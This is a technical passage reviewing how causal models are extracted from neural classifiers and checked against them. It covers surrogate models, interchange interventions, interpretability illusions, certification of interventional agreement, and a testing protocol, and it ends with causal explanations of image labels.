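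This design has no fidelity score, because the graph has links but no equations and so cannot predict a label. Sani and colleagues report how often each link reappears across the resampled versions, which measures stability rather than accuracy. They call the graph an intentionally coarse approximation and suggest testing it by editing images, for example by adding a realistic effusion to an X-ray. *OCCAM* (2026) describes a method for running such experiments on closed image classifiers. The method removes one concept at a time from a picture, records how the classifier's scores change, and combines the results into a map of which concepts affect which classes.

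### Distilling the classifier into a graph of concepts

*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) adds the structural equations. The method needs the classifier's scores, concept labels for the training examples, and a causal graph of the concepts, which can come from experts or from causal discovery. It does not need the classifier's activations.

The substitute has two parts. A neural network reads the input and gives each concept k a number uₖ, which stands for whatever the other concepts do not explain. Training pushes these numbers to be independent of one another. The estimate for the concept is then

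ĉₖ = σ(bₖ + σ⁻¹(uₖ) + Σⱼ wⱼₖ σ⁻¹(ĉⱼ))

where the sum runs over the concept's parents in the graph and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The classifier's score has a similar equation without the u term, so in this version the input can affect the score only through the concepts. To find a concept's effect, one sets it to a high or low value and computes the new score. In one online purchase, "suspicious device" had the largest effect on the fraud score.

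A second version, which Moreira and colleagues call local, lets the weights vary from case to case. Fidelity is 1 minus the average absolute difference between the two models' scores. The table gives fidelity as a percentage for two networks, one that detects warblers among other birds and one that detects fraud. A concept bottleneck is a network that predicts named concepts and then computes the label from them.

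| Substitute | Birds | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| DiConStruct, fixed weights | 94.3 | 96.6 |
| DiConStruct, local weights | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Concept bottleneck trained on the classifier's scores | 93.9 | 96.2 |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 96.3 | 97.9 |

The local version scores best because its weights depend on the classifier's score, so it receives the answer as an input. The fixed-weight figures are more informative, but they still make the substitute model look better than it is. Only 12.6 per cent of the bird pictures show warblers, so if the classifier's average score is close to that, a model that always answers 0 would reach 87 per cent.

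The concept names are less reliable than the scores. The substitute's concept predictions were right about 75 per cent of the time for birds and 83 per cent for fraud. Moreira and colleagues also assume that the list of concepts is complete, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. If the classifier relies on something missing from the list, training may attribute its influence to a listed concept that often occurs with it.

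Software can label concepts where people have not, but it makes mistakes. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that, for a related design, these mistakes are harmless if they are, on average, unrelated to the features the original network has learned. For example, this condition fails if the software misses yellow bellies mainly on birds photographed over water and the network detects water.

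### Training on edited inputs

Concepts that usually occur together are hard to separate using ordinary data. A restaurant with good food often has good service, so a substitute could rely on the wrong concept and still predict the classifier's ratings well. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore also train the substitute on how the classifier's output changes when only one concept changes.

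Wu and colleagues used restaurant reviews with labels for food, service, noise and ambiance, and classifiers that predict a rating from one to five stars. People had rewritten many of the reviews to change a single concept, for example from good food to bad food, which gave 19,684 training pairs. As a cheaper alternative, Wu and colleagues paired each review with another that had the desired concept values, which gave 74,574 pairs.

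The substitute, or proxy, learns to predict the classifier's output on both the original review and the rewritten one, without seeing the rewritten text. One version adds a special token to the original review to indicate the change. The other reserves a slice of the proxy's activations for each concept, such as food, and uses an interchange intervention to copy in that slice from any review where the concept has the desired value. The proxy therefore has to store the information it uses about food in the food slice.

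The test measures the error as the distance between the predicted and actual changes in the classifier's output on new rewritten reviews, so 0 is perfect. With human-written pairs, the version with reserved slices had an error of 0.45 for a BERT classifier, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. The error fell from 0.60 to 0.41 for a classifier based on GPT-2 and from 0.73 to 0.54 for an LSTM.

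The changed reviews helped because the proxy was trained to predict their effects, not just because they added data. Wu and colleagues gave the same reviews to a substitute that predicts the four concepts and computes the rating from them, but did not train it to predict the effect of a change. Its error for BERT was 0.73, almost the same as without the changed reviews.

The classifier is not really closed in this design, since each proxy starts as an exact copy of it, weights included.

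### Variables that only the substitute has

The main objection to all these designs is that the substitute's intermediate variables may have no counterpart in the classifier. For example, a substitute for network A could use two concepts, "x₁ is on" and "x₂ is on", and give label 1 if either holds. It matches A on all four inputs but lacks the link by which x₁ suppresses h₂, so its structure is right only for network B. Training on edited inputs would not help, because every edit produces one of the same four inputs.

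The reserved slices in Wu and colleagues' proxy illustrate the problem in a larger network. The researchers traced which words in one review affected the rating through each slice. In the proxy, "loud" stood out in the noise slice, and "friendly" and "waiter" stood out in the service slice. These contrasts were missing from the same slices of the original classifier. Training the proxy created the division into slices, although the classifier may hold the same information in another form.

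A named variable can also be accurate without affecting the model's output. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) give the example of a classifier that assigns the concept "red plumage" to every cardinal but recognises the bird by its crest. Their design, CCW-Net, converts the last hidden layer of a frozen network into one vector per concept and computes the output from these vectors alone. They measure how much of the effect on the output comes from concepts that are present in the input.

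In an aircraft control task, the share was 94.5 per cent for CCW-Net and 50.0 per cent for an earlier wrapper, although the earlier wrapper predicted the concepts almost as accurately. Two of the four concepts are present at any time, so an evenly spread effect would give 50 per cent. On bird pictures, the share was 91.3 per cent for CCW-Net and 41.6 per cent for a concept bottleneck. Part of CCW-Net's advantage comes from its design, which makes an absent concept's vector close to zero, so removing the concept changes little.

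Rountree and colleagues state that these effects belong to the wrapper's own causal model. For the birds, they trained the wrapper on the correct species rather than the frozen network's predictions, so the 91.3 per cent does not measure how well the wrapper matches that network.

Models that give similar answers can also rely on different parts of the text. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. It measured agreement by r², the share of the variation in one model's scores that a straight-line fit to another's explains. The median r² was 0.718 for the answers, 0.451 for the effects of deleting a sentence and 0.168 for deleting a word.

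These figures somewhat overstate the gap. Among questions whose correct answer is "true", agreement was 0.498 for the answers and 0.428 for the sentence deletions, and among the rest the two figures were about equal. Nobody had trained these models to imitate one another, so a substitute trained to imitate its target might do better.

### Matching the classifier under internal interventions

One reply to the objection is to require that a substitute agree with the classifier under interventions as well as on ordinary inputs. Each kind of intervention rules out some false substitutes. Editing reviews can expose a substitute that confuses food with service, and swapping h₂ can distinguish A from B. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes certificates of this agreement.

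Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, build internal interventions into the training. Their classifiers read an image and a text together. An encoder turns both into a hidden vector, and a small network called the head computes the label from it. The explainer works as follows:

1. It passes the hidden vector to the language model GPT-2, which learns to write an explanation of the label.
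2. Another small network converts GPT-2's word scores back into a vector.
3. A second head, with the same architecture as the classifier's, computes a label from this vector.
4. Training makes this label match the classifier's, both on ordinary inputs and after interchange interventions on a random 20 per cent of the neurons in both heads. It also pulls the second head's weights towards those of the first.

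This design needs the classifier's hidden vectors, access to its head, and written explanations. People had written the explanations for two of the three datasets, and GPT-4o generated the ones for the third, a collection of hateful memes.

To score fidelity, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues alter the hidden vector until the classifier changes its label, then check whether the explainer changes to the same label. The score combines this agreement with the share of cases in which the explainer produces a usable answer, and a perfect score is 100. In each cell of the table, the first score is for an explainer trained to match the classifier only on ordinary inputs, and the second is for the full method.

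| Classifier | Hateful memes | Image–text entailment | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MFB | 10.5 → 52.7 | 41.3 → 76.2 | 58.8 → 60.4 |
| VisualBERT | 40.7 → 51.5 | 68.9 → 63.8 | 9.9 → 40.2 |
| FLAVA | 45.2 → 25.1 | 67.6 → 68.5 | 29.0 → 44.9 |
| Qwen-VL | 65.6 → 66.0 | 69.6 → 80.8 | 8.3 → 28.7 |

The full method scored higher in 10 of the 12 cases and raised the average from 43 to 55. It is unclear whether the swaps caused this gain, because the full method adds both swaps and weight matching, and all runs used the same random seed. Agreement with the classifier on unaltered inputs is a poor guide to performance on this test. On the memes, the simpler explainer for VisualBERT matched the classifier perfectly on unaltered inputs but scored only 40.7 on this test.

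CAuSE gives the reply only limited support. It suggests that training with interventions can improve agreement under interventions. But the swaps take place only in the classifier's head and its near-copy, so they don't test the encoder, which does most of the interpreting of the image and text. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also offer a proof that the explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier. The proof assumes that the hidden vector passes through the language model unchanged. If it does, the explainer matches the classifier because both have the same vector and head, regardless of the sentence's content.

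The sentence is also not a variable that anyone can set. The second head takes as input GPT-2's scores for every word in its vocabulary, summed over the whole sentence, so information can affect the label without appearing in the text. When Qwen-VL labelled a photograph as showing a storm, the explanation was "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that this reveals a shortcut. Running the classifier on a colour version of the same scene would test that directly.

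### When a substitute is the sensible choice

A substitute model is useful to an outside auditor who has a classifier's predictions and a set of labelled concepts but cannot inspect the network. Causal discovery can help the auditor narrow down which concepts probably influence the predictions. It cannot show which parts of the network a concept acts through, so an engineer who has the network and wants to repair it should examine its internals.

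An auditor who can edit inputs and query the classifier often doesn't need a substitute. Wu and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite each review and ran the original classifier on the result. The error was 0.43 for the GPT-2 classifier and 0.49 for the LSTM, compared with 0.41 and 0.54 for the proxy with reserved slices. Current language models write much better than GPT-3, so direct editing is probably now the better option for text. A trained proxy is still useful where rewriting every input would be too slow or expensive.

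The case for a substitute is strongest when it can replace the classifier. Wu and colleagues' proxies rated reviews about as well as the originals, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) within 0.03 of theirs when trained on human-written pairs. The proxies also predicted their own responses to concept changes better than they predicted the originals' responses. For the version with reserved slices, the error was 0.36 rather than 0.41 for GPT-2, and 0.42 rather than 0.54 for the LSTM. If the proxy makes the decisions, it is the model that needs explaining, so the objection that its variables belong to a different model no longer applies.

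When the original model stays in use, Chlenski and colleagues advise measuring how valid a substitute is for the kind of explanation one wants. Even then, an average can hide large differences between cases. The team used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in a passage most influenced GPT-4o's answer. In the third of cases where Qwen found one sentence strongly supporting its own answer, it picked the right sentence 82 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, it did so 47 per cent of the time.

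## Checking that the model describes the network

A causal model can match a network's labels and predict the result of every swap between its inputs without describing how the network reaches those labels. Rival models may pass the same tests, and a flexible alignment may contain structure that the network lacks. A swap may act through a route that the network never uses on real inputs, or leave the network in a state that no input produces.

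### Several models can pass the same test

Muratore and Mathis point out that interchange intervention accuracy depends only on the outputs the causal model predicts, not on its variables, equations or graph. Two causal models that predict the same outputs therefore get the same score, even if they differ internally.

Network A, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), has two such models. In one, h₁ carries x₁, h₂ carries "x₂ and not x₁", and the label is 1 if either is true. In the other, the sum h₁ + h₂ carries the label itself, with no intermediate steps. On the input (1, 1), the first model makes x₁ = 1 a cause by itself, while the second makes the two inputs a joint cause. More swaps of the same kind will not decide between them, because each model already correctly predicts all 16 swaps of each of its variables.

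To find out how common this is, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that a computer could list nearly every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched it in two ways:

- **Network first.** They listed every part of the network that still computes XOR after they remove everything else, then every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates. They found 85 such parts with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations.
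- **Algorithm first.** They wrote down two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could carry each formula's intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. They found 159 such placements, and both formulas had some.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2 per cent did in the second. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that each reproduced the result.

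These counts overstate the disagreement. Many of the explanations differ only in where they place a step, and a network that computes the same quantity in several places has several correct placements. XOR also has only four input patterns, apart from added noise, so the tests are few and easy to pass. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. The more serious problem is that both formulas got perfect scores, so a researcher who had tried only one would have reported it as the network's algorithm.

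In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation never left a single candidate, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. They suggest a stricter rule, under which interventions must also justify leaving out the rest of the network. They also consider the more relaxed view that several explanations are acceptable if each can be used to predict and control the network well. That view is harder to accept when the goal is to find what caused a label, because rival models can imply different causes.

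### When the alignment does the work

Distributed alignment search looks for a variable by rotating the activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map from activations to variables, including curved ones. Network B illustrates the danger of allowing any such map. Its hidden neurons copy the inputs, so h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, with no suppression. A researcher might wrongly propose that some part of B carries "x₂ and not x₁", as h₂ does in network A.

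If the researcher swaps h₂, the proposal correctly predicts 14 of the 16 results. The best single direction, which combines h₂ with a small negative amount of h₁, raises this to 15. A curved map can do better still:

u = h₁ and v = h₂(1 − 0.9h₁)

For the values that occur here, one can reverse this map with h₂ = v/(1 − 0.9u). Swapping v now gives the predicted label in all 16 cases. On the input (1, 1), for example, v is 0.1. Copying it into a run on (0, 0) gives h₂ = 0.1, which is too small to change the label, as the proposal predicts. But v is small on (1, 1) because of the factor (1 − 0.9h₁), which is part of the map and not of the network. A researcher who trusted the perfect score would wrongly conclude that x₁ pre-empts x₂ in B.

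Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this works very generally. For any network and any algorithm, some reversible map makes every swap come out as the algorithm predicts, if five assumptions hold:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for digital images and text.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that would produce it.
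4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task, so its ordinary outputs match the algorithm's.

The second assumption means that the activations identify the input, so a map can assign them whatever values the algorithm gives its variables on that input. The third means that, for any combination of values after a swap, some activation leads to the predicted output. The reverse map can return that activation, so the resulting map amounts to a lookup table.

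Network A violates the second assumption because its hidden state is the same for (1, 0) and (1, 1). No map, even a nonlinear one, can therefore recover x₂ from the hidden layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if one ignores rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely give different inputs different hidden states.

They also tested how easy such maps are to learn, using a small reversible neural network as the map. On the equality task from the original study of alignment search, rotations had worked well in the first layers but much less well in the third. This curved map had nearly perfect scores in every layer, so the scores no longer seemed to show where the network computes the equalities. The map also scored over 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights.

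A second experiment used language models that complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", where the right answer is "Ann". The proposed causal model has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. Of four language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. With a curved map, all four scored 100 per cent before any training. The largest began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but with the most complex map it scored nearly 100 per cent at every stage.

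Some high scores are still informative despite the theorem. In the largest model, the score for linear maps rose roughly as the model's ability improved, and came close to 100 per cent only at the end of training. This is a reason to restrict the search to linear maps, as Muratore and Mathis do. With that restriction, the test would also have shown that the proposal about network B was false, though only through one swap in 16.

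Using only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and researchers have found some features that networks don't store this way. Linear maps can also give misleading results. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that a linear map scored higher than the network's own accuracy.

A second defence is to test the map on new inputs, because the theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists but not that a map learned from limited data will work on other data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the curved map's score was low. A random split of one dataset is too weak a test. In the main experiments, maps succeeded on examples not used in training, even for untrained networks, because those examples were of the same kind as the training examples.

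### Dormant routes

Linear swaps can mislead too, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show with a network that just copies a number. It has three hidden neurons:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The input reaches the output through h₃. The neuron h₁ varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The neuron h₂ is connected to the output but is dormant, since it is 0 on every input. The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and copies in values from a run on x = 5.

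| Part copied in | Hidden state afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

The swap in the third row changes the output exactly as if the direction carried x. The swap works because the direction reads the difference between the inputs in h₁ and writes half of it into h₂, which then affects the output for the first time. In the fourth row, copying both neurons completely has no effect, which reveals the problem.

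Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the feedforward block of layer 8 and another in the residual stream just after it. Earlier research had found no significant contribution to the task from that feedforward block. The first number in each cell is the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that the swap removed. A value above 100 means that the model on average prefers the wrong name after the swap. The second number is the percentage of predictions that changed to the wrong name.

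| Swap | Feedforward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7 / 4.2 | 140.7 / 74.8 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 / 0.2 | 127.5 / 63.1 |
| All activations at that location | −8 / 0.0 | 123.6 / 54.8 |

In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects. In the feedforward block, removing the part of the direction that has no connection to the output eliminates most of the effect, and swapping the whole block slightly increases the preference for the right name.

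Such directions are probably common. The block turns 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on different names, objects and sentence templates, but this did not expose the problem. Replacing the block's weights with random ones was more revealing. They could still find a direction, and its effect was even stronger, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the block has learned.

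Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed alignment search, dispute this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object that the check for a disconnected part also rejects good directions. In the copying network, they apply it to h₃, which both sides agree really carries x. After they remove the disconnected part of h₃, the swap outputs 1.8 instead of 5.

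That figure depends on whether the vector is rescaled. Removing part of a direction leaves a shorter vector, which Wu and colleagues use at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define the check as a swap along the line through that vector, which means rescaling it to length 1. The output is then 5, so h₃ passes, but so does the misleading direction. Because the network has a single output, only one direction in its hidden layer affects that output, and both candidates reduce to that direction. The check therefore cannot distinguish them in this network, but the complete swap in the last row of the first table can.

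The objection about the size of the effect is stronger. GPT-2 gets about 92 per cent of these sentences right, and the direction in the feedforward block flipped only 4.2 per cent of predictions, a result Wu and colleagues would count as finding nothing. They note that the preference measure can exaggerate an effect. A swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half of the preference without changing the prediction. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a task, so three with an effect of this size could together change the answer.

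Makelov and colleagues also found directions that made a larger model complete a fact wrongly, for example by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues criticise this experiment because each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. A trivial causal model that always returns the source's answer would pass this test.

The two sides agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the naming task, they too found scores of about 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the feedforward block. The disagreement is about what a successful swap through a dormant route means. Wu and colleagues consider it a genuine discovery about the network, not an illusion. This is reasonable if the aim is to control the output. But explaining a particular label requires identifying the route that produced it, which is h₃ in the copying network.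 Including a dormant route in an extracted causal model is therefore an error, even if swaps through it succeed every time.

### Activations that no input produces

The copying network's real inputs produce only hidden states of the form (x, 0, x). Wu and colleagues call the set of states that inputs can produce the data-induced submanifold. The misleading swap produces (3, 2, 1), which is outside this set, but the correct swap of h₃ also produces a state outside it, (1, 0, 5). Wu and colleagues write that interchange interventions stay in the set by construction, but this is true only of the copied values, not of the resulting mixture of old and new values. A state outside the set is therefore a reason for caution, but it is not enough to reject a model.

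A more useful test is whether the later layers receive values they never normally receive. This helps with the earlier doubt about network A, where the verdict that x₁ = 1 alone causes the label on (1, 1) relies on a state that no input produces. In that state both hidden neurons are 0, as they are on the input (0, 0), and the label depends only on those neurons, so the last step of the computation works normally. By contrast, when a swap sets both hidden neurons to 1, the label shows only what the network computes outside the cases it handles in practice.

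Curved maps make the problem worse. With the map that gave network B a perfect score, copying v from (0, 1) into a run on (1, 0) sets h₂ to 10, although h₂ never exceeds 1 on the inputs in question.

One way to detect such cases is to compare the activations after a swap with ordinary ones. Makelov and colleagues did this for the feedforward block in GPT-2, measuring its output along the direction that later parts of the model use to choose between the names. The output differed only slightly between the two name orders on ordinary sentences, but strongly and in the opposite direction after the swap. Muratore and Mathis give another reason for using linear maps, which is that they let researchers compare the size of an edit with the changes that swaps between real inputs produce.

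Researchers can also avoid unnatural states by swapping whole layers or editing the image. Neither method isolates a single internal variable, so both are better for checking a proposed model than for finding one.

### Testing where the candidates disagree

If several models fit, an intervention helps to choose between them only if they predict different results for it. Only two of the 16 swaps of h₂ can distinguish "h₂ carries x₂" from "h₂ carries x₂ and not x₁", so a randomly chosen swap has a one in eight chance of being useful. A researcher who compares the predictions first needs to run only one swap.

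Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues turn this idea into a general method in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026). They first prove that passive observation cannot replace it. Suppose two candidate models fit everything anyone has observed but disagree on 40 per cent of the possible interventions. Any model an auditor reports must disagree with at least one of them on at least 20 per cent of the interventions, and that candidate could be the true one. More observational data don't help, because both candidates fit those too.

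Their method is a loop:

1. Keep every candidate model that fits the observed data.
2. Find the cheapest permitted intervention for which two remaining candidates predict different outputs.
3. Carry it out on the network.
4. Discard the candidates that the result contradicts, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when no intervention up to a chosen cost separates any two remaining candidates.

When the loop stops, all the remaining candidates agree with the network on every permitted intervention up to that cost, provided that the true model was among the candidates at the start. The true model is never contradicted, so it is never removed, and the loop stops only when all the remaining candidates make the same predictions about these interventions. Checking this condition doesn't require knowing which candidate is true. The method doesn't find a unique model, because the remaining candidates may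 still differ about interventions above that cost, or in ways that never affect the output.

Finding the separating intervention that departs least from the observed case is NP-complete in general, so the method suits small causal models with a limited set of interventions.

### The coloured-digit study

Khanzadeh and colleagues tried the method on image classifiers. Each image shows three handwritten digits in colours from green to red: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. A digit of 5 or more counts as large. A small pointer selects the left digit and a large pointer selects the right one. The label is 1 if the selected digit is large. For example, if the pointer is 7 and the right digit is 9, the label is 1.

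In the observed images, large digits are always close to red in colour and small ones close to green, so a network that uses only colour can label all of them correctly. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. When the researchers recoloured one digit or replaced it with a digit of the other size, the networks' labels differed from the shape-based labels in 26 per cent of cases. Labels based only on colour differ from the shape-based labels equally often, so the networks had apparently learned the colour rule. Choosing colours at random for one digit in ten during training reduced the disagreement to 3 per cent.

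For the main test, Khanzadeh and colleagues built 18 networks with a known layout. Each digit has its own small network ending in a single unit, and a router passes on the value of the selected digit's unit. These units are the intermediate variables of the causal model. The auditor knows the layout but not whether each unit responds to shape, colour or a mixture of the two. The model of one image has 72 unknown values, and 3,000 observed images leave 69 of them partly or wholly undetermined. Because there are infinitely many candidate models, a solver checks the stopping condition over the whole range of possible values, and the guarantee holds to within 0.05 in the output probability.

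For the 15 networks that followed this layout, the loop needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, out of about 210 permitted. The average total cost was 4.0, compared with 33.9 for interventions chosen at random with the same stopping test. These results use a cost limit of 0.5, which allows limited recolouring but not replacing a digit. With a limit of 1, which allows a digit to be replaced, the average was 37.6 interventions out of about 760.

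The true values were among the candidates for 96 per cent of the images. All 1,728 runs on these images ended with a correct certificate. For the remaining images, 12 per cent of the certificates were wrong.

The other three networks contained a bypass. Their router ignored the pointer's unit and read the pointer through a second small network. The unit and the second network always agreed on the observed images, so the bypass could not be detected from the data. The certificates were still correct for interventions on the image. When the set of interventions also included setting the pointer's unit directly, 97 per cent of runs with a cost limit of 1 ended with a wrong certificate. Setting the unit changed nothing in the network, but every candidate predicted that it would change which digit the router selects. Because the candidates all agreed, the loop never tested this prediction.

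Khanzadeh and colleagues therefore add a separate round of random interventions after the loop. Twenty interventions exposed 69 per cent of the wrong certificates, and 93 per cent in a simpler version of the study with only pure red and pure green digits. A probe would not have helped in that version. The pointer's size could be read correctly from the ignored unit for 99 per cent of digits in the "wrong" colour, so a probe would have supported the intended model even though the output never used the unit.

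These networks are unusually easy to audit because each variable has its own unit. In an ordinary classifier, a researcher would first have to learn an alignment between the variables and the network, and any error in it would carry over to the certificate. The study shows that one can certify a causal model of an image classifier under favourable conditions. The main condition is that the true model is among the candidates, and one cannot confirm this from the certificate.

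### A test protocol

No single score detects all these failures. A researcher with a proposed model and an alignment can run the following tests, starting with those that don't require knowing how the network's units are connected.

1. **Hold out whole kinds of input and intervention.** Test data should contain names, objects or backgrounds that never appear in the data used to learn the alignment. For a bird classifier, one could learn the alignment on some species and test it on others. If the alignment comes from swaps of one variable at a time, the test should include swaps of two at once.

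2. **Repeat the search on a random network.** Use the same architecture, the same causal model and the same kind of map, but random weights. If the score is about as high as before, the alignment is probably supplying the structure. Randomising only the component under test, as Makelov and colleagues did, is a sharper version of this test.

3. **Score wrong hypotheses.** These should include rival models that give the same labels and a variable that has no effect on the label. The result shows how much of the score is free. For the false hypothesis that h₂ carries x₂ in network A, a part with no effect sets the baseline at 75 per cent, so the score of 87.5 is only halfway from the baseline to a perfect score.

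4. **Report the worst cases beside the average.** Break the score down by base, source and label. For the same hypothesis, all the failures come from the source (1, 1), where only half of the swaps succeed. A cluster of failures is also a good place to look for a missing variable, as Li and colleagues did in their logic task.

5. **Enlarge the swap.** If copying one direction changes the label but copying the whole component that contains it does not, the direction may work through a dormant route. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers provides a second check, and comparing the resulting activations with ordinary ones provides a third.

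6. **Look for bypasses from both sides.** First set each variable by hand and check that the label responds as predicted. Then hold all the model's intermediate variables fixed while changing the input. If the label still changes, information is reaching it by another path. In network A, a model that contains only h₁ fails this test, because x₂ can still change the label through h₂.

7. **Finish with random interventions.** These should include ones on which every candidate model agrees. If a model is wrong about a share ρ of the permitted interventions, about ln(1/β)/ρ random ones will expose it with probability 1 − β. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a model that is wrong about 5 per cent of interventions, one needs about 60. If it is wrong about only 1 per cent, one needs about 300.

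## Turning the extracted model into an explanation

A model that has passed these tests predicts how the network responds to interventions. To explain why the network gave a particular image its label, a researcher still has to specify the outcome, list and test the candidate causes, measure how widely they hold, and describe the path from input to label.

An invented example with the structure of network A illustrates these steps. Suppose that a checked model of an image classifier has these variables:

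- R is 1 if the photograph shows a tennis racket, and S is 1 if it shows white shorts.
- F is 1 if the network detects a racket frame: F = R.
- C is 1 if the network counts clothing as evidence of a racket: C = S ∧ ¬R.
- The label is "racket" if F ∨ C.

The photograph in question shows both a racket and shorts, so F is 1 and C is 0.

### From the question to the answer

**An explanation needs a fixed outcome and a fixed contrast.** The label alone may not describe the outcome precisely enough. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show a photograph that ResNet50 labelled "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels preserved the label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A researcher who also wants to explain the confidence has to define the outcome as the label plus a minimum confidence.

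The contrast is the label that the network might have given instead. Kelly and Chockler find a contrast by masking a set of pixels that is both sufficient and necessary for the original label. When they did this to a picture of a colobus monkey, the label changed to "guenon", another monkey. Those pixels therefore explain why the network gave the label "colobus" rather than "guenon", but not why it gave a monkey label at all. In the racket example, the contrast is any label other than "racket".

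The candidate causes are R = 1 and S = 1 at the input level, and F = 1 and C = 0 at the intermediate level. Searching the levels separately helps because R = 1 and F = 1 lie on the same path and shouldn't count as independent reasons. The algorithm of Strobel and colleagues allows this, since a user can restrict which variables may be causes and still let the algorithm hold the others fixed.

Testing each candidate shows that R = 1 is a cause if we hold C at its actual value, 0, and that S = 1 is not part of any cause, as with x₁ and x₂ in network A. F = 1 is also a cause.

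The explanation should also mention any variable that had to be held fixed. In one of Strobel and colleagues' loan examples, the network gives an applicant a risk score of 0.66, where 0.5 or more counts as high risk. High expenses are a cause by themselves, because lowering them reduces the score to 0.41. Negative cashflow is also a cause, but only if the applicant's unsecured debt is held at its actual value, which is none. An applicant told only that negative cashflow was a cause might correct it and still be rated high risk.

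**Computing α and β.** Suppose that, out of 100 photographs, 60 show a racket and shorts, 20 only a racket, 10 only shorts and 10 neither. R = 1 and S = 1 are each always sufficient for the label, so each has a β of 1. R = 1 is a cause whenever it holds, so its α is also 1. S = 1 is a cause in only 10 of the 70 photographs that show shorts, the ones without a racket, so its α is 1/7. In the depth-two model, both facts would have a goodness of (1, 1), so goodness would not distinguish the racket from the shorts.

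The explanation should report the route that led to the label. It might read: "The network detected a racket frame. The shorts alone would have been enough, but they don't affect the output when the network detects a frame." Running a pixel-explanation tool with F as the outcome, instead of the label, then shows where in the picture the network found the frame.

### What is hard to compute

Kelly and Chockler prove that in the depth-two model, deciding whether a set of pixels is a sufficient, necessary or complete (both sufficient and necessary) explanation is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Part of the difficulty is that adding more of an image's pixels can change the classifier's label. In one picture, a small set of pixels was enough for "ladybug", but adding a few more changed the label to "eft", a young newt.

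A small extracted model makes the search manageable. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 variables, too many to check every combination. With 12 two-valued variables, an exact search has at most 3¹² = 531,441 combinations. Strobel and colleagues' brute-force search finished every test case with up to 20 variables, taking a median of 92 seconds with 20 variables.

Searching only for small causes makes it possible to handle more variables. With a limit of eight variables per cause, Strobel and colleagues' faster method solved almost all cases with up to 38 variables. However, the limit excludes larger causes, and only 59.4 per cent of the causes in their unrestricted searches were small enough to meet it. Among the 115 completed cases in their main test, 18.3 per cent had no minimal cause and 68.7 per cent had several, so a single cause is often an incomplete answer.

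Some models allow a much faster calculation. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, compute each input's degree of responsibility, which is 1/(k + 1) if k other inputs must change before the outcome depends on this one. When the intermediate variables form a tree and each input appears only once, two passes through the tree are enough. The first pass, from inputs to output, counts how many inputs must change to flip each intermediate variable. The second, from output to inputs, adds up the changes required elsewhere in the tree before the outcome depends on each input.

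In the formula (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ x₃, with all inputs at 1, the first pass computes that making either side of the ∨ false takes one change. The formula is false only when both sides are false, so flipping any one input changes the result only after one change on the other side. Each input therefore has a responsibility of 1/2.

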